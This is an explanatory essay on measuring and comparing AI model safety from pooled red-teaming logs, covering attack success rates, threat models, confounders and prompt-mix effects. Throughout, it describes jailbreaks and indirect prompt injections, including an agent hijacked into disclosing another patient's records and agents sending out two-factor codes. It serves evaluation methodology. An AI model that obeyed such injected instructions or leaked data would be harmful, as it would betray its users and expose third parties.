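# Comparing the safety of AI models from pooled red-teaming logs

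## What red-teaming logs record and how success rates are counted

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. For AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, that looks for flaws, unforeseen behaviour and ways to misuse a system. A red-teaming log is the testers' record of what they tried, against which model, and what happened. Companies, government institutes, universities and competition organisers all produce these logs, and each log covers only some models and some kinds of attack. People may therefore pool several logs to judge which model, or which class of models, is less safe. Whether the pooled logs support that judgement depends first on what each log counts.

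Most of the attacks in these logs are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user phrases a request to get around the restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with a crime. Prompt injection is possible because applications give the model one long text that combines the developer's instructions with material from less trusted sources, and the attacker puts their own instructions into that material. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user of the system, and indirect if the attacker plants the text in an email, a file or a web page that the model will read later. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking", since the usual target is an agent, meaning a model that can act through tools such as a mailbox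 or a command line.

A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function J(R; P), which takes the model's response R and the original harmful request P and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The log stores this result.

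### One entry, from goal to outcome

In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a month-long public red-teaming competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest of its kind to that date. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings.

In one setting, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its system prompt (the standing instructions an application gives a model) had rules against looking up anyone except the current user and against sharing anyone else's records. Participants tried to get it to disclose another patient's records. They opened a chat with the agent, whose underlying model went by a code name, wrote a message, read the reply, and continued or started again. Zou and colleagues reproduce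 a successful chat in which the agent calls its look-up tool for a different patient and discloses the file.

The participant then submitted the conversation. Depending on the setting, a program, a majority vote of three language models, or both judged it. A program can judge cases like this almost mechanically. In a similar task, where the attacker wanted to overwrite another user's data, it compared the user number in the tool call with that of the current session. Participants could appeal a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI.

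So the outcome in the log is the final verdict from a series of judges, and it is sometimes wrong. For example, one task required the agent to produce French, which its instructions forbade, and a participant got a pass with a single French word repeated a hundred times.

### Where the logs come from

Competitions yield the largest logs, and their rules shape what people try. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a break (a successful attack) scored once per participant, model and behaviour, so nobody gained points by eliciting the same behaviour from the same model again. New tasks appeared every week, and the rules banned scripts. Participants chose which models and tasks to spend time on, but the platform kept their failures as well as their successes.

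A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, so few people report failed attacks. The Gray Swan competition also paid for success, with a $300 bonus for the first person to break all of a given week's tasks on a given model, but it kept the failed chats on record.

Automated test runs produce more consistent and complete logs. A script sends every model the same requests using the same attacks, and records every response, including those where the attack failed. *SoK* (2025, short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of prompt security, reports a run of this kind. It tested 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence on the same 100 harmful requests, giving up to 166,200 responses, each assessed by three judges.

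Some collections keep only the attacks that worked. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, for example, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI published a well-known dataset of 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreak conversations by professional red teamers. The dataset is useful for building defences or automated attackers, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out the total number of tries or goals.

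In the experiment behind the dataset, red teamers tried 240 harmful requests against each of four defences, all applied to the same small Llama model. Up to three people tried each request, with 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 124 requests against one defence (51.7%) and 211 against another (87.9%). A reader with only the successes would see the counts but not the rates. The dataset would be the same if the second defence had faced 2,000 requests with the same 211 successes, but the success rate against it would be 10.6%, and that defence would look the safer of the two.

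The released file omits even some of the successes that make up the numerators. Across the four defences, the successes on those requests add up to 685, but the file contains only 537 conversations, presumably because Li and colleagues, with the help of lawyers, removed many behaviours related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### Per attempt and per goal

Even when a log includes failed attempts, there are two common ways to compute an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a model faces G goals, and s of the n attempts on each goal succeed, where n and s may vary by goal.

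- ASR per attempt = the sum of s over all goals, divided by the sum of n over all goals.
- ASR per goal = the number of goals for which s is at least 1, divided by G.

If ten goals get 100 attempts each and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per goal, meaning the share of goals with at least one success, is 100% if each goal has two successes and 10% if all 20 are on one goal. Neither rate determines the other. When every goal gets up to N attempts, the rate per goal is called ASR@N, and it can only stay the same or rise as N grows.

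Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while jailbreaking studies report the share of goals achieved. Competition organisers often do report the share of attacks that succeed, so a table that pools both figures under one heading combines different measures.

### One competition, at 1.5% and at 100%

The 2025 competition produced both kinds of number, and they differ greatly. Gray Swan (2025) divided each model's total breaks by its total chats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the lowest rate, with 1,613 breaks in 110,089 chats (1.47%, or about one in 68). Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, with 4,951 in 76,228 (6.49%, or about one in 15).

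The results for the 22 models add up to 62,137 breaks in 1,797,957 chats, or about 3.5%. The much-quoted "1.8 million attacks" are chats, since the totals match. Zou and colleagues call them attempts in one place and adversarial prompts in another, but one chat can hold many prompts. The rules of a later arena, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, allow unlimited turns in a chat.

The paper first reports 100% as a rate per goal on the same chats, because participants repeatedly broke every model on every behaviour. It also reports "near 100%" for a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built afterwards. They checked the successful attacks with a stricter judge, drew up to five for each pairing of model and behaviour, and ran the resulting 4,700 against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition.

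| Published figure | Numerator | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.47% to 6.49%, by model | breaks | all chats with that model |
| 100% | behaviours with at least one break | all behaviours in the competition |
| 20% to 60%, by model | behaviours that one saved attack broke | all behaviours in the benchmark |
| near 100% | behaviours that 10 to 100 saved attacks broke | all behaviours in the benchmark |
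| 12.7% overall | successes | not stated |

In the third row, each behaviour has a single attack, so the rate per attempt and the rate per goal are equal. The choice between them therefore cannot explain why models fail 20% to 60% of the time on this benchmark and less than 7% of the time in the competition. The models and the judge differed somewhat, but most of the gap must come from the attacks, because the benchmark consists of attacks that had already worked on some model, while the competition's denominator included every false start.

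The follow-up competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Success rates per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers reran 2,679 saved successful attacks against the same models, the two rates rose to 2.5% and 45%, which they had expected for this reason. Participants broke Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 behaviours, a per-goal success rate of 35%.

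*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7% over all categories of attack (the last row of the table). This cannot be breaks divided by chats, because it is nearly twice the rate of the worst model in the published results. In the follow-up competition, participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if they thought it had worked. Dziemian and colleagues count 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. These rates are close to the 3.5% and 12.7% of the year before. The older 12.7% may therefore be a rate per submission, though an average over behaviours could also produce it.

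If nobody submitted a chat, no judge saw it, and it counts as a failed attack in a per-chat success rate, whatever the agent did.

### What an entry has to contain

For someone else to use a log in a comparison later, each entry needs more than a prompt and a verdict.

| Field | Use in a later comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Goal, in its full wording | Finding the same request in other logs; counting per goal |
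| Attack type | Comparing like with like: in the 2025 competition, the average success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones |
| Exact model version and settings | Telling variants apart: Claude 3.7 Sonnet has two lines in the 2025 results, 1.47% with extended reasoning and 1.61% without |
| Date | Fixing which state of a hosted model the attacker met |
| Attacker, under a pseudonym | Seeing whether a few skilled people account for most of the successes |
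| Attempt number, failures included | Computing a rate per attempt, or ASR@N for a chosen N |
| Full response, with tool calls | Letting a second judge grade the same material |
| Judge, with version and pass mark | Knowing what "success" meant: Dziemian and colleagues required scores above 7 out of 10 for how well the agent's answer hid the attack |

Automated platforms can save nearly all of this with little effort. The platform behind *SoK* stores the prompts, responses, verdicts, settings, query counts and timestamps for each run. *SoK* treats results on hosted models as measurements tied to a date, since the provider can change the model afterwards.

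An analyst can fill some gaps in a log later. If the log includes the text of an attack, the analyst can work out the attack's type, as Dziemian and colleagues did by having a language model label the strategies in their competition's attacks long after participants wrote them. If the log includes the full response, a new judge can grade it. Most other gaps remain. Chouldechova and colleagues found that faulty comparisons are often impossible to repair unless the experimenters logged their data in fine detail. They had to run their own experiments because reanalyzing existing logs could not answer their questions.

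Rerunning an attack produces new data but does not recover the original data, because model responses vary from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated saved attacks on the same models they had broken, many failed the second time. The original model may also have changed, or its provider may have withdrawn it. Failed attempts that nobody recorded cannot be rerun at all. Scale AI's dataset leaves out every model response, so outsiders cannot check its verdicts with a different judge.

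Sometimes the missing field exists but is confidential. When Gray Swan published the 2025 results, it still listed seven of the 22 models under code names at the laboratories' request. Those seven account for 21,425 of the 62,137 breaks. An outsider comparing open-weight models (those anyone can download) with closed ones, or one developer with another, could not classify about a third of the breaks.

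## What it means to say that one class of models is less safe

Suppose Gray Swan had named all 22 models, so that an analyst could assign each of the 62,137 breaks to a developer and a class. The analyst could then add up breaks and chats for the open-weight models and for the closed ones, and compare the two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that people base on a comparison like this:

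- A descriptive claim is about the log. Attackers succeeded in a larger share of these chats when the model was open-weight.
- An inferential claim is about attacks outside the log. A new attack, drawn from a stated population of attacks, is more likely to succeed against an open-weight model.
- An evaluative claim is a judgement. Open-weight models are less safe.

They explain the difference with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial. Saying that the treatment improves survival is a claim about future patients, which needs statistical inference. Calling it superior also requires deciding that three-year survival is the right measure and that side effects and cost don't outweigh the gain.

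### The threat model and its two conditions

An inferential claim needs that stated population of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criterion, s, gives the correct verdict on every response: 1 if it really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it isn't. The judge in a log only approximates s.
- The goal distribution, D, specifies which harmful requests matter and in what proportions. The requests in a log are a sample from D, and not always a good one.
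- The conditions, C, cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, such as the number of attempts and the kind of access to the model.

Given a threat model, each AI model has an attack success probability, α. This is the probability that an attacker working under C achieves a goal drawn from D, with s deciding what counts. It is the estimand, the exact quantity that a study is trying to estimate, and the ASR in the log is the estimate. The argument for when ASRs can support a safety claim then goes like this:

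1. A claim that one model is less safe than another has to hold beyond the log, so it concerns the two success probabilities and not the two observed rates.
2. The probabilities bear on relative safety only if it makes sense to compare them. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would lack it, and so does a comparison of a rate per attempt with a rate per goal.
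3. The observed rates bear on the probabilities only if they are valid measurements of them. This is measurement validity.
4. If both conditions hold, and the difference is too large for sampling error to explain, the ASRs support the claim.

A precise definition doesn't guarantee coherence. One could define success as any response containing the word "hibiscus", to use their example. Every model would then have an exact α, but a ranking by α would have nothing to do with safety.

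Measurements are often invalid because of the requests used. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities, and took this as a sign that OpenAI's ban on such uses was failing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so the high rate mostly measured how often the models answer questions they are arguably allowed to answer.

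Running every model through the same procedure does not guarantee that the results are comparable. If a developer has trained its model on the test questions, the test measures something different for that model. A judge may also make more errors on one model's responses than on another's. Different procedures can still give comparable results. For example, a test of toxic speech for Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but can apply one definition of toxicity to both.

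Chouldechova and colleagues treat comparable estimands as necessary for a meaningful comparison. This seems slightly too strong, because a comparison of different estimands can still be informative when the analyst knows which way the difference biases the result. Suppose attackers achieve 30% of a set of goals against model A with one attempt each, and 20% of the same goals against model B with up to 100 attempts each. A's rate within 100 attempts would be at least 30%, and B's rate with one attempt would be at most 20%, so A is more vulnerable at either budget, sampling error aside.

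The framework also doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples. One verified break proves that a model has a vulnerability, however many attempts it took, and a developer can start to fix it without knowing how often attacks succeed. Failure to find a break proves much less. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls a jailbreak universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one domain of misuse, reports none for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. For models like these, it gives only a lower bound on what a systematic attacker would have to spend. Participants in the 2025 competition broke every model, so ranking those models requires a rate or another measure of difficulty, such as cost.

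### The estimand for two models and for two classes

For models A and B, the estimand is α_A − α_B, with s, D and C the same for both. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) adapt a checklist for defining estimands from clinical trial guidelines. An evaluator has to specify the metric, the population it applies to, how to acquire data (including how to handle missing data), and how to summarise the results.

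A claim about classes adds a second population, because the models themselves now vary. There are two ways to define the estimand:

- For a fixed list: the average α of the listed models in class 1, minus the average α of the listed models in class 2.
- For a wider population: the expected α of a model drawn from class 1, minus the expected α of a model drawn from class 2.

The fixed-list version suits someone who wants to compare seven particular models. People usually mean the population version when they say "open-weight models" without naming any, since they expect the statement to cover models that nobody tested, including next year's. Both versions also require a choice about how much each model counts in the average. Equal weighting treats an obscure model like a popular one, and weighting by number of users could give a different answer.

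NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, similarly distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its performance on the broader universe of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Likewise, two classes of models can differ significantly when only the tested models are compared, but not when the comparison extends to the classes as a whole, because the sample of models is usually tiny.

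### Why more prompts don't help

Suppose each class has k independent models, and the true success probabilities within a class have a standard deviation of σ. Each model faces n prompts. Then the variance of the difference between the two class averages is approximately

2 × [σ²/k + α(1 − α)/(kn)].

The second term is the error from sampling prompts, which shrinks as n grows. The first term doesn't depend on n. With σ = 10 percentage points and four models per class, the first term alone gives a standard error of √(2 × 100/4), or about 7 points. The table adds the second term for an α of around 30%. The last column shows the result of treating every prompt in a class as an independent observation of that class.

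| Prompts per model | Standard error of the class difference | Standard error if prompts are the units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 7.1 points | 0.3 points |

If σ has to be estimated from the same eight models, the gap between the classes needs to be about 17 points before a conventional 95% interval excludes zero. The analyst in the last column, with 80,000 prompts in total, would call a one-point difference highly significant. Going from four models per class to eight would reduce the standard error to 5 points, which no number of extra prompts could do.

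Models from one developer tend to share training data, safety methods and sometimes an underlying model, so the success probabilities of attacks on them are correlated. If the correlation between each pair is ρ, then k models carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, three models with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.15 independent models.

For the fixed-list estimand, which covers only the eight tested models, σ isn't a source of error, prompts are the right units, and the last column is roughly correct.

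### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with US models

The best-known claim of this kind comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). It summarises tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models, three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Opus 4). The tests covered 19 benchmarks, most of them about capability.

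Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The ratio of 12 doesn't show how often agents followed the malicious instructions, but *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one hijacking task, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

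This is strong evidence that the tested DeepSeek model is less robust to these attacks. The jailbreaking gap is 86 points, and CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model, which if anything favours DeepSeek. Only an extremely bad judge or set of requests would produce a gap that large between equally robust models.

But people immediately made broader claims. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction saying the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). CAISI's report was more careful and included a disclaimer, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general".

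The sample of Chinese models consists of three models from one developer, two of which are versions of R1. With only one developer, it can't show how much Chinese developers differ from each other, so there is no way to calculate a standard error for the class. A claim about foreign AI would also need models from other foreign countries, and the sample has none.

CAISI later tested a model from another Chinese developer, with mixed results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on each model, using a separate development set to pick the best one for each attacker task and route of entry, and then measured how often the chosen attacks worked. They never worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than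 the closed US ones. Its developer may have trained it against the public attacks, though CAISI gives no explanation.

Results differed for other threat models. GLM-5.2 refused most overtly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten agentic tasks that required developing a software exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones. So the claim that Chinese models are easier to hijack is false for at least one Chinese model and one set of attacks, while the claim that they answer more sensitive biology questions than US models has so far held up in CAISI's tests.

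### Open-weight against closed models

Studies that compare open-weight with closed models have reached different results. The largest gap comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Even if the standard deviation within each class were 25 points, the standard error of a difference in averages would be only about 6 points, so a 49-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in which models were chosen. Correlation between models of the same family weakens this conclusion somewhat but probably doesn't come close to overturning it.

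*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests agents, also concludes that open-weight models lag significantly behind proprietary ones in safety. But it bases this on one open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which can't show how much open-weight models vary. Direct attacks on that model succeeded 70.0% of the time and indirect attacks 32.8%. The paper places gpt-oss in the less safe group, whereas CAISI counted it among the US models that came out ahead of DeepSeek.

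*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found no systematic advantage for proprietary models when harmful requests were rephrased as verse. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 100% of a set of curated poems and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10%, while two open-weight models failed on 85% and 50%. The paper concludes that the provider matters much more than whether the weights are open. The wide variation between models supports that conclusion, but it also makes the study weak evidence that the two classes are equally safe. If each class had ten models and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between class averages would be 13 points, and a real difference of 20 points could easily go undetected.

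These studies needn't contradict each other, because they have different goal distributions, conditions and lists of models. They also differ in what they count as the "model". Closed models often run behind the provider's filter, which blocks some attacks before or after they reach the model. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of defences for systems with several agents, tested GPT-5 behind Microsoft Azure's filter and two other closed models, Claude Sonnet and Haiku, without one. The two Claude models often behaved more like a locally run Llama than like GPT-5. Direct prompt injections succeeded about one time in three against GPT-5 with the filter and about four times in five against a model without one. *ChannelGuard* therefore reports its results by whether a filter was present, and states that they don't support a general claim that open models are less safe.

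CAISI's 2026 assessment has this difference built into its design. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services with the providers' safeguards on, including specialised classifiers where the developer had configured them. It downloaded the open-weight models and ran them on its own servers with no added safeguards, and warns that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. (Ticong writes that in the 2025 evaluation all the models ran on local weights. This can't be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic have never released.)

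Comparing closed models behind a filter with open models that lack one is sensible for a company deciding whether to rent a closed model or host an open one, because the company would get each model in roughly that condition. The comparison doesn't show whether the closed models have better safety training. That is a different estimand, with different test conditions, and readers can't tell which of the two they have from a log that doesn't record the filter.

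The attacker's access matters just as much. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can alter the weights to stop it refusing requests, so CAISI describes its results from prompting alone as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse such a model. A criminal who plants instructions in an email to someone else's agent cannot alter the weights of the model it runs on. Open weights could therefore make a model much less safe against misuse by its own user, but make little direct difference to hijacking.

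### More capable, larger and newer models

CAISI notes that more capable models were not uniformly more robust in the indirect prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Greater capability could make a model safer, because the model understands its instructions better, or less safe, because it can do more for an attacker.

Comparing safety is difficult partly because a model's capability affects whether an attack counts as successful. In CAISI's earlier work on hijacking, an attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. If a weak agent obeyed the attacker but failed to complete the task, the attack would count as a failure and the agent would look safer than it is. CAISI's newer test records partial as well as full completion, which should help.

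Newer models aren't reliably safer either, even from the same developer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models on the two families of attack that all three faced. The ASR per attempt was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. A simple one-shot persuasion attack accounted for much of the difference, succeeding in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and only 0.42% on Fable 5. The study is a good comparison of these three models, but it provides only one counterexample to the claim that newer models are safer.

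Size is harder to isolate, because large models also tend to differ from small ones in age and developer. The study of robotic health attendants examines size and release date as separate factors alongside openness, but its medians for the two classes are not adjusted for either. One of its proprietary models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3%, as bad as the worst open-weight models, which the paper attributes to the model's age.

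### Confounders tied to class

A confounder here is something that differs between the classes and also affects the success rate. If every model in one class has it and none in the other does, statistical adjustment cannot separate its effect from that of the class, and the analyst needs different data.

| What differs | Example | Comparison that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider-side filter | CAISI tested closed US models with filters and open-weight models without | The same model with and without the filter |
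| Release date | DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, about seven months before GPT-5 | Models released around the same time |
| Capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, then eight months old | Models with similar capability scores |
| Developer | All three Chinese models in the 2025 evaluation came from DeepSeek | Several developers per class, or open and closed models from one developer |
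| Reasoning setting | CAISI ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and DeepSeek V4 Pro at "max" | Each model at several settings |

The examples for capability and reasoning come from CAISI (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that didn't test safety. It estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best US ones by about eight months, so an analyst comparing leading models from the two countries can't match them on both release date and capability. The best option is probably to report one comparison matched on release date and another matched on capability, and check whether the safety gap appears in both.

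Whether to adjust for differences in filters, age and developer depends on the claim. A company choosing among the products on sale today can ignore the reasons for a difference in safety, because it will get all three along with the model. A government considering limits on open-weight releases needs to know how much openness itself affects safety. gpt-oss and GPT-5 are useful to compare for that purpose because they share a developer and came out in the same month, though they still differ in capability and in the filters around them.

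### Class averages and individual models

Even a well-established difference between two classes only weakly predicts which of two individual models is safer. Suppose the classes' true averages of α differ by 10 points, and α is normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 10 points. If someone picks one model at random from each class, the model from the "less safe" class will be safer about 24% of the time.

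A class average can also describe none of the models in the class. In *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025), which tested attacks on models that grade students' code, the closed models split into two groups. GPT-4.1 mini was the easiest model to jailbreak, while Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most types of attack fairly well. The open models fell in between. The two classes would therefore have similar averages, and someone who relied on the average to choose a closed model could get either the most vulnerable grader in the study or one of the most robust.

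## How differences in prompt mix distort pooled rates

A single model's attack success rate depends on which attacks it faced, just as a class average depends on which models are in the class. Two models could be equally easy to hijack through an email, and equally easy to hijack through a code repository, but still have different rates in a log because one route succeeds more often than the other and people attacked one of the models mostly by email. In that case, the prompt mix (the proportions of each kind of request, attack and setting in the log) confounds the comparison between the models.

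### Splitting a gap into rates and mix

Suppose an analyst divides a log into strata, which are groups of entries alike in the features that matter, such as attack type and setting. For model A, let w_Ak be the share of its attempts that fall in stratum k, and r_Ak the success rate of those attempts. The crude pooled rate, all successes divided by all attempts, is then a weighted average:

R_A = Σ w_Ak × r_Ak, summed over all strata k.

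Only the r terms describe how the model responds to a given kind of attack. The w terms describe what attackers or testers chose to do. The gap between two models splits exactly into one part for each:

R_A − R_B = Σ ½(w_Ak + w_Bk)(r_Ak − r_Bk) + Σ ½(r_Ak + r_Bk)(w_Ak − w_Bk)

The first sum is the gap that would remain if both models had faced the average of their two mixes. The second is the part of the gap caused by the difference in mix. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this split in 1955, and demographers use it to compare the death rates of a young population and an old one, for example.

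*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* provides real stratum rates for an example. Its attack types included tree search, an automated search that adapts to the model's replies, and a one-shot persuasion attack. The mixes in this table are invented.

| Model | Tree search | Persuasion | Share of tree search in the log | Crude rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 30% | 4.66% |
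| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 70% | 3.64% |

The crude gap of 1.02 points is the sum of a rate part of 3.04 points and a mix part of −2.02. Two thirds of Opus 4.8's disadvantage therefore disappears from the crude gap only because its log contains more of the weaker attack. With shares of 20% and 80%, the gap would vanish. With more extreme shares, Fable 5 would look worse despite doing better against both attacks, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

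### Choosing a target mix

To remove the effect of prompt mix, the analyst applies the same weights, π_k, to every model's rates. These weights add up to 1 and form the target mix. The standardised rate of model A is Σ π_k × r_Ak.

If one model has the lower rate in every stratum, as Fable 5 does here, it has the lower standardised rate under any target mix. Otherwise the choice of mix can decide the ranking. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report a developer publishes alongside a model), Anthropic gives the results of a one-week bug bounty in which Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied, with 0.19% of attacks succeeding against each. The rates by setting were not tied:

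| Setting | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.10% | 0.41% |
| Tool use | 0.35% | 0% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% |

A company that runs coding agents should prefer Sonnet 5 on these figures, and one whose agents handle email and bookings should prefer Opus 4.8. (Rates this low probably rest on a handful of successes, so neither preference should be strong.)

The target mix is part of the threat model because it determines how much each attack counts, so whoever will rely on the comparison should choose it. A company can use the mix of tasks its own agents perform, adjusted for where it expects attacks. A regulator may want to give more weight to the attacks that would do the most damage. Benchmark makers, who don't know their users, often weight every scenario equally, but this is also a choice of mix. In a benchmark with 18 tool-use scenarios and 8 computer-use scenarios,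 it gives tool use more than twice the weight of computer use. Whoever chooses the mix should do so before seeing the rates, because someone who has seen them can often pick a mix that makes their preferred model look safest.

Standardisation also needs overlap, meaning that every model has attempts in every stratum to which the target mix gives weight. If nobody tested model A in stratum k, r_Ak doesn't exist, and no reweighting of the log can supply it. Entering zero would reward the model for not being tested. The analyst has three honest options:

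- Drop the stratum for every model, and make a claim only about the strata that remain.
- Report bounds. If the untested strata have a total weight of u, and the tested ones contribute S to the standardised rate, the full rate lies between S and S + u.
- Estimate the missing rate from similar models or strata, and state the assumption.

A nearly empty stratum causes a milder version of the problem. A single stratum with a weight of 20%, ten attempts and a true success rate of 10% adds a standard error of 1.9 percentage points to the standardised rate, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

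Standardising also corrects only for differences that the strata capture. If the strata are settings, and skilled attackers concentrated on one model within each setting, skill still confounds the standardised rates.

### How mixes come to differ

In a competition, the prompt mix depends on which models and scenarios participants choose to attack and when they move on. They tend to move on once an attack succeeds, particularly if the rules encourage it. In the Sonnet 5 bounty, for example, each red teamer could submit only one successful attack per scenario per model.

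Stopping after success distorts the crude rate because hard scenarios take more attempts and so make up more of the log. If an attacker tries a scenario until something works, and each attempt has a probability p of working, the scenario takes 1/p attempts on average. Over many attackers, the crude rate therefore approaches the harmonic mean of the scenario rates rather than the ordinary average. Suppose model X has success rates of 50% and 2% in two scenarios, while model Y has 10% in both. An attacker needs about 52 attempts on X to succeed once in each scenario and about 20 on Y, so the crude rates are 3.8% and 10%. With equal weights, the standardised rates are 26% and 10%, which reverses the ranking. Real attackers also give up on hard scenarios, which reduces those scenarios' share of the log, so readers can't tell from the log whether the crude rate is too high or too low unless it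 records the scenario of each attempt.

Attackers also adapt. Someone who finds an attack that works on one model will try it on other models and scenarios, so later entries in the log contain stronger attacks than earlier ones. A model added halfway through therefore faces a different mix of attacks from one included from the start.

#### Gaps in coverage

Automated test runs avoid these problems but often have gaps. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, covers 19 models but didn't test five of them, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, on one block of 20 attacks. Attack success varied substantially between tasks, so averages over all the attacks used on each model would not be comparable.

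The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 has a larger gap. Its testers made about 50,000 attempts with static templates (fixed disguises for a request) on each of those two models, and got 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. They did not run this attack on Fable 5.1. The average success rate for tree search and persuasion, weighted equally, is 8.19% for Fable 5.1 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8. If each model had faced 5,000 attempts of each type and an analyst pooled them with the static ones, the rate for Opus 4.8 would fall to about 1.1%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 would stay at 8.19%. Fable 5.1 would then appear 7.5 times as easy to break as Opus 4.8, although it was only 1.4 times as easy on the two attacks that both models faced.

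Sometimes the scoring deliberately counts different prompts for different models. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin, and scores a model's safety on a task only if the model can complete the twin. This stops a model from looking safe because it was too weak to do damage. With the Claude Code tool, Opus 4.8 passed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the corresponding risky tasks. A weaker model would pass fewer twins, probably the easier ones, so its harm rate would describe a different set of tasks. A fair comparison would use only the tasks whose twins both models passed.

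#### Dates and duplicates

Logs from different dates contain different attacks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. It initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The detector hadn't changed, so the attacks must have. (The dates are partly a reconstruction, since Piet and colleagues sampled many of the attacks according to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website.)

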